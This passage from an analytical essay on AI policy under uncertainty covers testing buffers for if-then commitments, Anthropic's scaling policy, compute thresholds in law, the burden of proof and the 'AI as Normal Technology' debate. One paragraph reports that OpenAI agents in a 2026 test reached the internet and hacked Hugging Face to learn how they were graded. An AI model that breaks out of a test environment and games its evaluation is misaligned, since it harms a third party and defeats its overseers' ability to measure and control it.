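Karnofsky recommends such a margin, which he calls a buffer, but its size depends on a forecast of speed. A developer that expects seven-month doubling and sets the trigger 2.4 times below the danger point will get only about five months' warning if the doubling time is really four months. If the doubling time is really seven months, a developer that allowed for four will start almost seven months sooner than it needed to.

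Infrequent testing requires a larger margin, because a model could cross the trigger just after one test and nobody would know until the next.

| Doubling time | Margin if the developer notices at once | Margin with tests every three months | Margin with tests every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 4.8 | 8.0 | 13.5 |
| Seven months | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.4 |

The error-cost formula also applies to the choice of margin. If the wider margin causes a loss of 1 through needless delay when doubling takes seven months, and prevents a loss of 99 when it takes four, the wider margin is worthwhile as soon as the chance of four-month doubling is above 1%. Judging whether the chance is that high is a forecast, but a more modest one than a timeline. Two people whose timelines differ by 20 years may well agree about the next nine months if they look at the same recent test scores. They are most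 likely to disagree if one of them expects AI to speed up AI research.

A developer can avoid forecasting the speed of AI progress by building safeguards before it needs them. It then spends money before there is evidence that the safeguards are needed, so the reasoning about safety budgets applies. Karnofsky also expects developers to use if-then commitments for planning. A company that expects a dangerous ability in "N years" can hire enough people to have the safeguards ready by then. This is useful advice, but it requires a forecast of when the ability will arrive.

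Lead time matters less when governments can repair the harm afterwards. *How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty*, a Financial Times opinion piece by a law professor at Penn State, proposes that legislatures pass laws now that take effect only when official statistics reach set levels. Heavy job losses, for example, could trigger extra unemployment benefits and higher taxes on the rich. A government can compensate people some months after they lose their jobs, so it can wait for the figures before acting, which it can't do with engineered pandemics.

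### Jumps between tests

The margin also assumes that AI doesn't improve too much between tests. Suppose each interval between tests carries a 2% chance that a model goes from below the trigger to beyond the danger point. If tests are six months apart and the intervals are independent, the chance that this happens at least once in six years (12 intervals) is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21%. To keep the total below 5%, the chance per interval would have to be at most about 0.4%.

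Testing twice as often helps only if it more than halves the chance of a jump between one test and the next. It should do so if the ability grows steadily, but it may not help much if the jump comes with a single new model. In that case, it makes more sense to test each model before anyone uses it. Even that would miss some jumps, because people can make an existing model more capable with better prompts, further training or new tools.

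Anthropic's record shows how hard it is to keep to a numerical margin. Its first policy mentioned a sixfold scaling buffer and required tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one domain hadn't been designed to establish the buffer. It had no techniques for predicting a buffer with confidence, so it relied on rough predictions and past observations. It thought the risk was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but said this might change. It also extended the testing interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush.

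Rushed tests can miss some of a model's abilities, so the longer interval between tests may have been an improvement. But if an ability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six. The decision would therefore have seemed safer the slower someone expected progress to be.

By May 2025 the policy allowed Anthropic to release a model under its standard safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, calls for a strong argument that a model is safe, rather than a fixed safety level, because Anthropic can't yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model,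 or within 30 days of determining that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

A footnote in that policy can be used to estimate how much warning the old buffer gave. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold a year, so "effective" scale grows ninefold. If the buffer referred to effective scale, a factor of six would give about ten months' warning. If progress doubled in speed, so that two years' growth happened in one, effective scale would grow 81-fold a year and the same buffer would last about five months. Safeguards that take nine months to build would be ready in time in the first case and four months late in the second.

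### A trigger that went off on a forecast

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if it can "observe or expect" AI abilities improving at double the normal rate and automated research is a plausible cause. To judge this, it has to compare the rate of progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. That comparison gets harder as AI does more of the work, because nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without it.

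On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In a safety report published a day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading.

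Acting on an expectation is reasonable when safeguards take months to build. But this commitment was triggered without evidence of the ability itself, so it can no longer serve as a compromise between people with different forecasts. A company that expected slower progress could have decided from the same test results that it had not met the threshold. Forecasts were part of such policies as early as 2023, when OpenAI's first framework promised stronger security if the company reached a high level of risk or was "forecasted to reach" one.

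The "then" part of a commitment can also depend on predictions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 it separated the measures it would take by itself from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. It reasoned that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. Karnofsky had suggested an escape clause for this situation, which applies when a developer outside the commitment is "close to" building a more capable model. A developer that uses the clause has to predict what a rival is about to do.

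*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, suggests a test of whether developers keep moving their thresholds. It imagines triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as a model behaving in a way that looks deceptive, argues that models have now met or nearly met them all, and concludes that companies should pause. The exercise is useful, but anyone who writes triggers afterwards knows which ones models have met. People in 2020 might have chosen different triggers or asked for stronger evidence of deception.

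### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly used a cruder measure, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk. Its provider must test it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and concentrates on transparency. For example, large developers must publish their safety frameworks. A 2023 US executive order also used 10²⁶ operations as its threshold for reporting duties, until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

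As Koessler and colleagues note, the EU set a lower threshold than the executive order and attached heavier duties to it. Heavier duties make a false alarm more burdensome, which alone is a reason for a higher threshold. If the two sets of duties were equally good at preventing harm, the EU was acting as if a model of a given size was more likely to be dangerous, or as if missing a dangerous one would do more harm. It may instead have expected the heavier duties to prevent more harm. Politics could also explain the difference.

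A limit set as a fixed number of operations goes out of date as algorithms improve. If efficiency grows threefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, after about two years developers can get from 10²⁵ operations, the European limit, what used to take 10²⁶, the Californian one. Legislators would have to keep lowering the limit to match a certain level of ability, or keep raising it to cover only the most advanced models, because the largest training runs also grow. Legislators who leave the number alone are predicting that neither change will matter much before the next revision.

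Koessler and colleagues would use these limits only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, defend them on similar grounds. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. If a law only requires developers to register large models, a false alarm means some unnecessary paperwork. Suppose registration costs $100,000, and failing to register a dangerous model would lead to an extra $1 billion of harm because officials would hear about it too late. Registration is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1 in 10,000. Most people in the dispute could accept that, whatever their timelines, although the $1 billion figure assumes that officials would use the information well.

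### The burden of proof

Some disputes about AI policy concern how much evidence a government needs before it acts at all. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., January 2025) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but a government that waits for stronger evidence may act too late.

Calls for "evidence-based" policy usually favour waiting. Casper and colleagues quote several, including a letter in which members of Congress opposed a Californian AI safety bill because there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. They also quote Narayanan and Kapoor, who think estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI are meaningless because there are no past data to check them against.

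A standard of proof works as a threshold even if nobody attaches a number to it. Someone who will act only when danger is more likely than not has set the threshold at 50%. By the error-cost formula, that makes sense only if a false alarm is as bad as a miss. Someone who wants to be 95% sure is treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss. Either threshold could be right for a measure that would do great damage if it proved unnecessary, but its supporters have to argue that a false alarm would be that bad. Saying that the evidence is weak is not enough, because weak evidence can justify a precaution that would do little harm.

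Casper and colleagues add that the evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and some harms are hard to measure. A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and those successes were part of the reason engineers neglected the warnings. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight would complete nine of them 39% of the time. A perfectly safe shuttle would always complete them, which makes it only about 2.6 times as likely to produce that record. AI's record so far is similarly weak evidence about models much more capable than any now in use.

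They also show how closely some of today's arguments resemble ones that benefited the tobacco industry. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The resemblance is a good reason to ask who gains from delay. But it doesn't show that the evidence about AI is stronger than the sceptics think, since people also demand proof of dangers that turn out not to exist.

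The two sides are closer than this suggests. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, whose 2024 article is one of the main targets, ask for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive rules. They want governments to start with 15 measures that would produce more evidence, such as registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Both positions fit the formula, which requires more evidence when a false alarm would do more harm. Opponents who fear that registration will lead to stricter rules are in effect adding the harm from those rules to F. Casper and colleagues reply that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded people to adopt them.

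When the evidence is ambiguous, whether a model needs safeguards can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic (2026), in announcing the February rewrite, described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. A laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A model in this zone would need strict safeguards if the law required developers to prove it safe, but none if officials had to prove it dangerous. Anthropic put the burden on itself and added the safeguards, but found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies to do the same. Two officials who both see a 5% chance that such a model is dangerous would disagree about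 requiring safeguards if one acts at 1% and the other waits for 50%.

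## Can any AI safety policy do without probabilities?

Some policies need no probabilities because they are at least as good as every rival in every future. Such a policy dominates its rivals, and anyone who accepts the loss estimates can choose it without a view about p.

None of the agency's three programmes dominates. A dominant programme would have to lose no more than 20 if transformative AI comes early, to match the crash programme, and no more than 10 if it comes late, to match the slow one. The conditional plan that waits for an alarm comes closest, but even with an alarm that never fails, it loses 40 if transformative AI comes early. It would dominate all three only if emergency measures worked as well after an alarm as they do when started immediately.

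A small addition that helps in every future is easier to find than a whole programme that does. Suppose that running a rule that makes developers report serious incidents adds 1 point of loss, but the rule prevents 4 points of harm in the early future and 2 in the late one. Whichever programme the agency has chosen, the rule lowers its loss by 3 points in the early future and 1 in the late one. Someone certain of early arrival and someone certain of late arrival should therefore both accept it.

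### Why few policies dominate

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives one reason in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He lists several ways the arrival of powerful AI could go badly, including engineered pandemics, AI that escapes human control, and a few people taking power over everyone else. Restricting access to the best models helps against some of these dangers, and distributing AI widely helps against others, so a measure that reduces one danger can increase another.

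A loss table can hide a policy's dependence on probabilities. Suppose a rule limits the most capable models to approved users and makes no difference if transformative AI comes late. If it comes early, the rule reduces the loss by 30 points if the danger is bioterrorism but increases it by 10 if the danger is a small group seizing power. An analyst who thinks the two dangers equally likely will enter a reduction of 10 for the early future, and the rule will seem to need no probabilities because the table never shows it increasing the loss. But the rule does more harm than good if the chance that the danger is a seizure of power is above 75%.

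Dominance also assumes that the choice doesn't affect which future comes about. Suppose the agency adds free computing power for safety researchers to the mixed programme, and this cuts the losses from 55 and 30 to 54 and 29, so the new version dominates the old one. If the researchers' discoveries also speed up AI development and raise p from 30% to 40%, the expected loss still rises from 37.5 to 39.

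Choosing the dominant option can leave everyone worse off when outcomes also depend on other people's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates dominance with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two isolated people does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both cooperated. If two countries are in this position over AI, racing dominates holding back for each of them, and both end up worse off than under a treaty they could enforce, which a government would overlook if it considered only what it could do alone.

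### No-regret policies compete with one another

People who call a policy no-regret usually mean that, in every future, it is better than doing nothing. That is a weaker claim than dominance, because the same money, staff or legislative time might do more good elsewhere.

Suppose the agency is considering three additions to its programme. Each needs the same team of officials for a year, and their benefits add together.

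| Addition | Points saved if early | Points saved if late | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency response team | 12 | 2 | 2 + 10p |
| Incident reporting | 7 | 5 | 5 + 2p |
| Public education about AI | 1 | 6 | 6 − 5p |

Incident reporting, the response team and public education are each better than doing nothing in both futures. If the agency has enough officials for two of them, it should always include incident reporting, whatever p is. It should add the response team if p is above about 27%, and public education if p is lower. If it has enough officials for only one, incident reporting is the best choice only if p is between about 14% and 38%.

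The more limited an agency's resources, the more it needs a forecast, even when it is choosing only among measures that everyone supports. Some good measures don't displace each other, because they use different resources. Protecting whistleblowers takes legislative time but little money, while a research grant takes money but usually no new law. A government can also increase the budget, but it then has to compare the extra spending with hospitals or tax cuts.

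Keeping options open also costs money. In *Import AI 473*, Clark describes a RAND paper that advises the United States to pay now to preserve its freedom of action, because nobody knows which AI strategy will turn out best. How much it should pay depends on how likely it is to need those options.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known attempt to base AI policy on measures that help in any future is *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Narayanan and Kapoor's category of "normal" technologies includes ones as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because companies, professions and governments take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies.

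In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recognise that policymakers face a dilemma if experts keep disagreeing about whether AI is a normal technology or a potential superintelligence. Nonproliferation, which means limiting who can get powerful AI, might help to contain a superintelligence. But if AI is a normal technology, nonproliferation would concentrate the market in a few companies and make the resulting problems worse. Encouraging open-source AI has the opposite advantages and drawbacks. They doubt that a compromise between the two would work, and they also reject cost-benefit analysis because they consider estimates of catastrophic risk too unreliable.

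Instead they propose two principles. Value pluralism means preferring policies that people with very different values can accept, and avoiding restrictions on freedom that some of them could reasonably reject. Robustness means preferring policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions are wrong. They apply both principles through resilience, the capacity of a society to limit harm and recover from it, and sort the measures into four groups.

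| Group | Examples | Narayanan and Kapoor's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience of society in general | A free press, fair labour markets | No regret |
| Groundwork for defences and policy | Research funding, transparency rules, experts in government, international cooperation | No regret |
| Measures against AI risks that help in any future | Early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and researchers | No regret |
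| Measures that spread AI and its regulation more widely | Open model releases, wide access to AI for defence, several competing regulators | Helpful if AI is normal, but might make a superintelligence harder to control |

There is good evidence that people can agree on much of the no-regret list without agreeing on timelines. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The project's members expect transformative AI far sooner and reject the essay's main predictions, yet they also recommend transparency rules, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and international cooperation. They call the pair "maybe 75% allies".

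People who agree on the list can still disagree about priorities. Narayanan and Kapoor want more of the research money to go to questions that matter if AI is a normal technology, such as how criminals actually use it. The AI Futures Project answers that such concerns already get most of the attention, and conference papers on problems like bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. Both sides support research funding, but they would divide it differently because they have different expectations of what AI will become.

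One item may not be a no-regret measure. Narayanan and Kapoor want to encourage defenders, such as software developers facing cyberattacks, to adopt AI. The AI Futures Project objects to relying on defensive AI because the defenders' AI offers no protection if it is misaligned too. In that case, installing AI throughout the defences of power grids and hospitals could make matters worse. The measure is probably still worthwhile, but that depends on such misalignment being unlikely or on defenders being able to limit what the AI can do.

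### Open models and the chance of superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that policymakers cautiously pursue the measures that spread AI more widely for now, and prepare to change course if AI develops differently. They acknowledge that these measures could do harm in one of the two futures, so the recommendation can't rest on dominance.

Let s be the probability that AI becomes a superintelligence that open releases make harder to control. Suppose the releases bring a benefit of 1 if AI stays normal and a harm of 19 if it doesn't. They are worthwhile only if 1 − s exceeds 19s, so s must be below 5%. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, s must be below 1%.

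Narayanan and Kapoor openly make a forecast. They call their account a prediction as well as a prescription, reject scenarios of sudden rapid progress, and consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. But they give no probabilities and say only that they are describing the "median outcome". A median isn't enough here, because someone could think slow change is the median outcome, still put s at 20%, and conclude that open releases are far too dangerous.

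The recommendation is considerably easier to defend if officials are ready to change course. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they would notice the danger and stop the releases in time to prevent the harm. The expected harm in the bad future then falls from 19 to 3.8, and the limit on s rises from 5% to about 21%, which would bring many people with moderate worries into agreement.

Nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. If stopping new releases would prevent only half the harm, the limit on s is about 8% instead of 21%. A government that regrets having several competing regulators could merge them, so the promise to change course is worth more there. "Cautiously" could also mean, for example, that a government encourages companies to publish models well behind the most capable ones, and waits to see how people use them before encouraging more.

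Officials also have to agree on what would count as a reason to change course. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test graded them. Many AI safety researchers treated this and similar incidents as a crisis for alignment. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) proposed a middle ground between that view and the one common among cybersecurity experts. People who see the same incident so differently are unlikely to agree on when to change policy unless they have decided beforehand what signs would justify it.

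The AI Futures Project disputes that open models involve such a sharp conflict. It doesn't recommend banning them while leaving corporate AI alone, and it expects the leading companies to reach dangerous abilities long before open developers do. If so, open releases may add little danger. If their harm were 4 instead of 19, open releases would be worthwhile at any s below 20%, even with no prospect of changing course.

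This camp prefers limits on the companies themselves and treaties between countries, which it thinks would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk from misaligned AI. In July 2026 some of its members published a plan to slow the development of superintelligence so that it takes perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan doesn't dominate either, because if AI is normal, the delay would postpone its benefits and prevent little harm. Both camps recommend policies that do well in the future they think likely.

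One of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments would avoid the need for s. They say that nonproliferation would fail even against a superintelligence, because too many people know how to build capable models, training keeps getting cheaper, and a defence that relies on a few companies fails if someone steals a model. If they are right, rejecting nonproliferation is better in both futures. The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading AI makes it easier for governments to respond to a shock. It asks whether officials could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. This part of the dispute is about whether controls work, which people can investigate without settling when superintelligence will arrive. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't fully justify promoting open releases, since they accept that these might make a superintelligence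 harder to control.

### Extraordinary government intervention

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the question in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from releasing some models.

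They describe three features that make an intervention more extraordinary: acting on harms that people expect but haven't yet seen, restricting people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypassing normal lawmaking, for example through emergency powers. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. They place voluntary testing before release low on this scale and call American export controls on chips a modest intervention. Licences for new models and restrictions on open ones would be much higher.

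Their main practical argument is that such restrictions gain little time. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, but AI needs no ingredient that is as hard to get, and they estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They conclude that governments should urgently strengthen their defences, for example by protecting hospitals and schools against cyberattacks and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

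This argument depends on a forecast of how long the gap will last, which is much narrower than a timeline for transformative AI. Even a short gap may be valuable if defenders use it well. Barak also doubts that anyone can block dangerous information permanently, but he supports limits on what models will say about biological weapons because they allow time for vaccines, early detection and better protective equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise accept that restricting access might help in the short run.

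They acknowledge that their own approach is difficult. Resilience needs new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they think decades of added procedures and veto points have left the American government bad at all three. They report that the federal government has taken no concrete action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, even though the two camps agree on them. This makes opportunity cost very important. If Congress can pass only one AI law in a session, a list of a dozen no-regret measures gives it no way to choose among them.

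Officials could start with whatever others have neglected. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) favours a broad portfolio of defences and calls resilience the most neglected part of it. Money spent on neglected work often achieves more, because nobody has yet taken the cheapest and most useful steps. Officials can check how much money already goes to each danger without estimating how likely it is. But neglect alone can't determine what to fund, since a danger may be unlikely enough that neglecting it is reasonable.

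### Helpful if the risk is negligible

In an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor proposed that governments choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

Aryeh Englander, a reader, argued in a comment that if nobody can estimate the risk, policies should also be helpful in the case where it is high. The essay calls restrictions on AI development "likely to increase x-risk", meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. Englander doubted that anyone could be confident of this when the risk itself is so uncertain.

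To apply both tests to the agency, suppose that doing nothing would lose 110 if transformative AI comes early and 40 if it comes late, and that the risk is negligible in the late future. The crash programme fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test because it loses 60 in the late future, more than doing nothing would. The slow and mixed programmes pass because they lose only 10 and 30. They also pass Englander's test, since they lose 100 and 55 in the early future, both less than 110. The choice between them still depends on whether p is above 31%. Englander's test would exclude a policy that makes things worse when the danger is great, but a policy can pass it by helping only slightly.

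More seriously, the 2024 test excludes insurance. A precaution that loses 1 point but would prevent 500 points of harm is worth taking if the chance of that harm is above 0.2%. It fails the test because it is a waste if the risk is negligible. An official who rejects it for that reason acts as if the chance were below 0.2%, despite believing that no estimate is reliable.

The test is still useful for finding measures with other benefits. Better vaccines and early detection of viruses would help against natural pandemics even if no one ever used AI to make a weapon. A government that funded all such measures first would do a lot of good before it had to argue about AI.

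### "Speculative" risks

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further observations settled whether it would. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty.

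The AI Futures Project interprets this as advice to give speculative risks less attention, though it acknowledges that Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly recommend that. It argues that nuclear war isn't so different from the risks called speculative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasts of a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%, and an unknown fact, such as a leader's secret plans, could settle that question too. It also compares the "speculative" label to reactions in early 2020, when some people noticed that Covid was spreading exponentially and others thought that predicting a global pandemic required too many unproven assumptions. It complains that people who are very uncertain about a danger sometimes act as if they were "certain that it's safe".

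This complaint is correct as a general point, although a single example chosen with hindsight can't show how often speculative dangers turn out to be real. The AI Futures Project itself mentions a false alarm, the Halley's Comet scare of 1910. The complaint also doesn't count against Narayanan and Kapoor's actual advice, which is to make reducing uncertainty a major aim of policy. Astronomers were right to keep observing YR4 even though it was never going to hit the Earth.

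But astronomers knew they had until 2032. Studying a danger before acting makes sense if the answer will arrive in time, and nobody knows the deadline for AI. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2045 can support ten years of research before any costly precautions, while someone who expects it in 2028 can't. The advice to investigate first therefore depends on a timeline, unless the government takes some precautions during the research.

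### Restrictions that others can reasonably reject

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about freedom doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is. They hold that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They argue that requiring a licence to develop certain models restricts freedom in this way, but funding defences against AI risks does not. They say this concern led many scholars to oppose California's AI safety bill in 2024, because the bill relied on premises the scholars didn't share.

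An official could put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and still accept this argument, because it concerns what a government may impose on citizens who disagree, not which option has the lowest expected loss. If an official refused to require licences for this reason, the critics would be wrong to infer a low p from the refusal. The argument applies only to governments. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to companies using risk forecasts for their own decisions, so the argument gives a company no reason to avoid stating the probabilities behind its own safeguards.

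The argument from legitimacy works by removing options. It may rule out a licence, but it can't determine the size of a research budget. If the agency decides that the crash programme's strict rules are illegitimate, it must still choose between the slow and mixed programmes, and for that it needs to know whether p is above 31%.

Narayanan and Kapoor's principle is also hard to apply consistently. The AI Futures Project asks whether their own aim of preventing AI from entrenching discrimination could meet the same standard, since people disagree about that too. A person who believes AI may kill her could also say that she reasonably rejects a policy that lets companies expose her to the risk. The principle as they state it covers what the state does to developers, so they would need a further argument for why her objection counts for less than the developers'.

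Governments need probabilities again if the principle allows exceptions. Kapoor and Narayanan say that precaution is sometimes warranted and that a more extraordinary measure needs a stronger justification. That seems right, since hardly anyone would let a company sell a product with an even chance of killing a million people just because some citizens dispute the estimate. But a government that would override that objection at 50% and respect it at one in a million has to choose a threshold between the two.

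## Do implied weights show what policymakers believe?

When the agency picks the mixed programme, a critic who accepts the loss table concludes that the agency puts p, the probability of early arrival, between about 31% and 46%. But the choice depends on how much is at stake in the early future as well as on how likely that future is. An outsider who sees only the choice can roughly estimate the product of the two, but not either one separately.

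### Probability multiplied by stakes

The mixed programme is better than the slow one when the odds of early arrival, p/(1 − p), exceed 20/45, and worse than the crash programme when they exceed 30/35. In each fraction, the numerator is the extra loss from the more urgent programme if transformative AI comes late, and the denominator is the loss that programme avoids if transformative AI comes early.

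Suppose early arrival would do three times as much damage as the table shows, whichever programme the agency chooses. The savings rise to 135 and 105 points, and the odds needed fall to 20/135 and 30/105, so the mixed programme is best when p is between about 13% and 22%. If everyone at the agency believes in the larger losses and privately puts p at 15%, the critic will wrongly say they put it at 31% or more, and cannot detect the mistake from the choice alone.

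If the early losses are k times those in the table, the mixed programme is best when k × p/(1 − p) is between about 0.44 and 0.86. An official who picks it and says that p is only 5% may be consistent, because at odds of 1 to 19 the mixed programme is best if the early losses are between about 8 and 16 times those in the table.

### Why watching more choices may not help

The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statisticians Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage hoped to measure people's beliefs by seeing which bets they would take. Savage's theory seemed to make this possible. Only one set of probabilities explains a person's choices if those choices obey certain rules of consistency and a given outcome is equally good or bad in every possible future. But we can't tell from the person's choices whether the second condition holds. Decision theorists call possible futures "states", and they call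 utility "state-dependent" when the value of an outcome depends on the state in which it happens.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane explained in 1990 that different probabilities can explain the same choices if the losses change too. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives a short proof. We can replace the probabilities that explain someone's choices with any others that give every future some chance, if we multiply the losses in each future by its old probability divided by its new one. The new probability cancels out, so every option keeps the same expected loss.

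For example, suppose one official puts p at 40% and accepts the loss table. A colleague puts p at 10% but thinks early losses are four times the table's early figures (0.4/0.1) and late losses are two-thirds of its late figures (0.6/0.9).

| Programme | Losses if early and late, for the official with p = 40% | Losses if early and late, for the official with p = 10% | Expected loss for both |
|---|---|---|---|
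| Crash | 20 and 60 | 80 and 40 | 44 |
| Mixed | 55 and 30 | 220 and 20 | 40 |
| Slow | 100 and 10 | 400 and 6.7 | 46 |

The two officials would also agree about every other programme whose losses they rescaled in the same way. Even after watching their decisions for years, an outsider could not tell which of them thinks early arrival is likely.

In an example that Baccelli adapts from the 1990 work, two currencies have different exchange rates in two possible futures. Suppose a dollar is worth one euro in future A and half a euro in future B, and someone is indifferent between winning $100 in A and winning $100 in B. An observer who counts in dollars concludes that she thinks A and B are equally likely. An observer who counts in euros sees from the same choices that she values €100 in A the same as €50 in B, and concludes that she gives A a probability of only one-third.

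Planners who count losses in pounds face the same difficulty, because losing a pound will matter less if AI makes almost everyone rich and could matter much more if it leaves most people without work.

### Choices that change the odds

The economist Jacques Drèze found a partial solution in 1961. Choices can reveal beliefs if the decision-maker can influence which future occurs, and governments may be able to influence when transformative AI arrives.

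Suppose the agency has chosen the mixed programme and can also sign a treaty that reduces the probability of early arrival by a quarter. On the table's scale, the treaty adds 3 points of loss in either future. For the official who started at 40%, p falls to 30% but the expected loss rises from 40 to 40.5, so this official would not sign. For the colleague who started at 10%, p falls only to 7.5%, but this colleague assigns a much larger loss to the early future, so the expected loss falls from 40 to about 38 and the colleague would sign.

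A decision about a treaty or a delay can therefore distinguish between officials who agree about every programme for coping with AI once it arrives. But the outsider also needs to know how much each official expected the treaty to reduce p, which is another belief. Baccelli's version of the result relies on further strong assumptions, for example that every way of influencing the future is equally burdensome to the decision-maker.

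### Ord's broad timelines and the reply about leverage

People can also disagree about stakes when they state their probabilities openly. In his essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nobody should hold a narrow timeline, because well-informed people disagree too much for any of them to be sure of being right. Even forecasters known for short timelines spread their estimates over decades. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

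He thinks people working on AI risk should spread their efforts across early and late dates too. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He also recommends hedging by giving short timelines somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify. He thinks governments hedge too little, while AI safety specialists may already hedge too much.

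The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with many of Ord's points but replied that most people should focus on short timelines. He puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. His argument also depends on leverage, which Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* defines as a strategy's expected impact if a given timeline turns out to be right. Greenblatt thinks work aimed at short timelines has more leverage because fewer people are doing it, the near future is easier to plan for, and AI is more dangerous if it arrives soon.

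A simple model shows how probability and leverage combine. Suppose each doubling of effort on either kind of work adds a fixed amount of good, and this amount is k times as large for short-timeline work, where k is its relative leverage. If p is the probability of short timelines, the best share of effort to give them is kp/(kp + 1 − p).

| Probability of short timelines | Leverage of short-timeline work, compared with long | Best share of effort for short timelines |
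|---|---|---|
| 20% | Equal | 20% |
| 20% | 4 times | 50% |
| 50% | Equal | 50% |
| 50% | 4 times | 80% |

A community that divides its effort equally between short and long timelines might think short ones have a 50% chance, or it might share Ord's 20% and believe that work on short timelines has four times the leverage. In this model, Greenblatt's 25% for the next two and a half years would justify giving them more than half of the effort only if work on them had more than three times the leverage. With his 50% for the next five years, any advantage in leverage would be enough. An outsider who inferred his probabilities from such a split and ignored leverage could easily think his timelines were shorter than they are.

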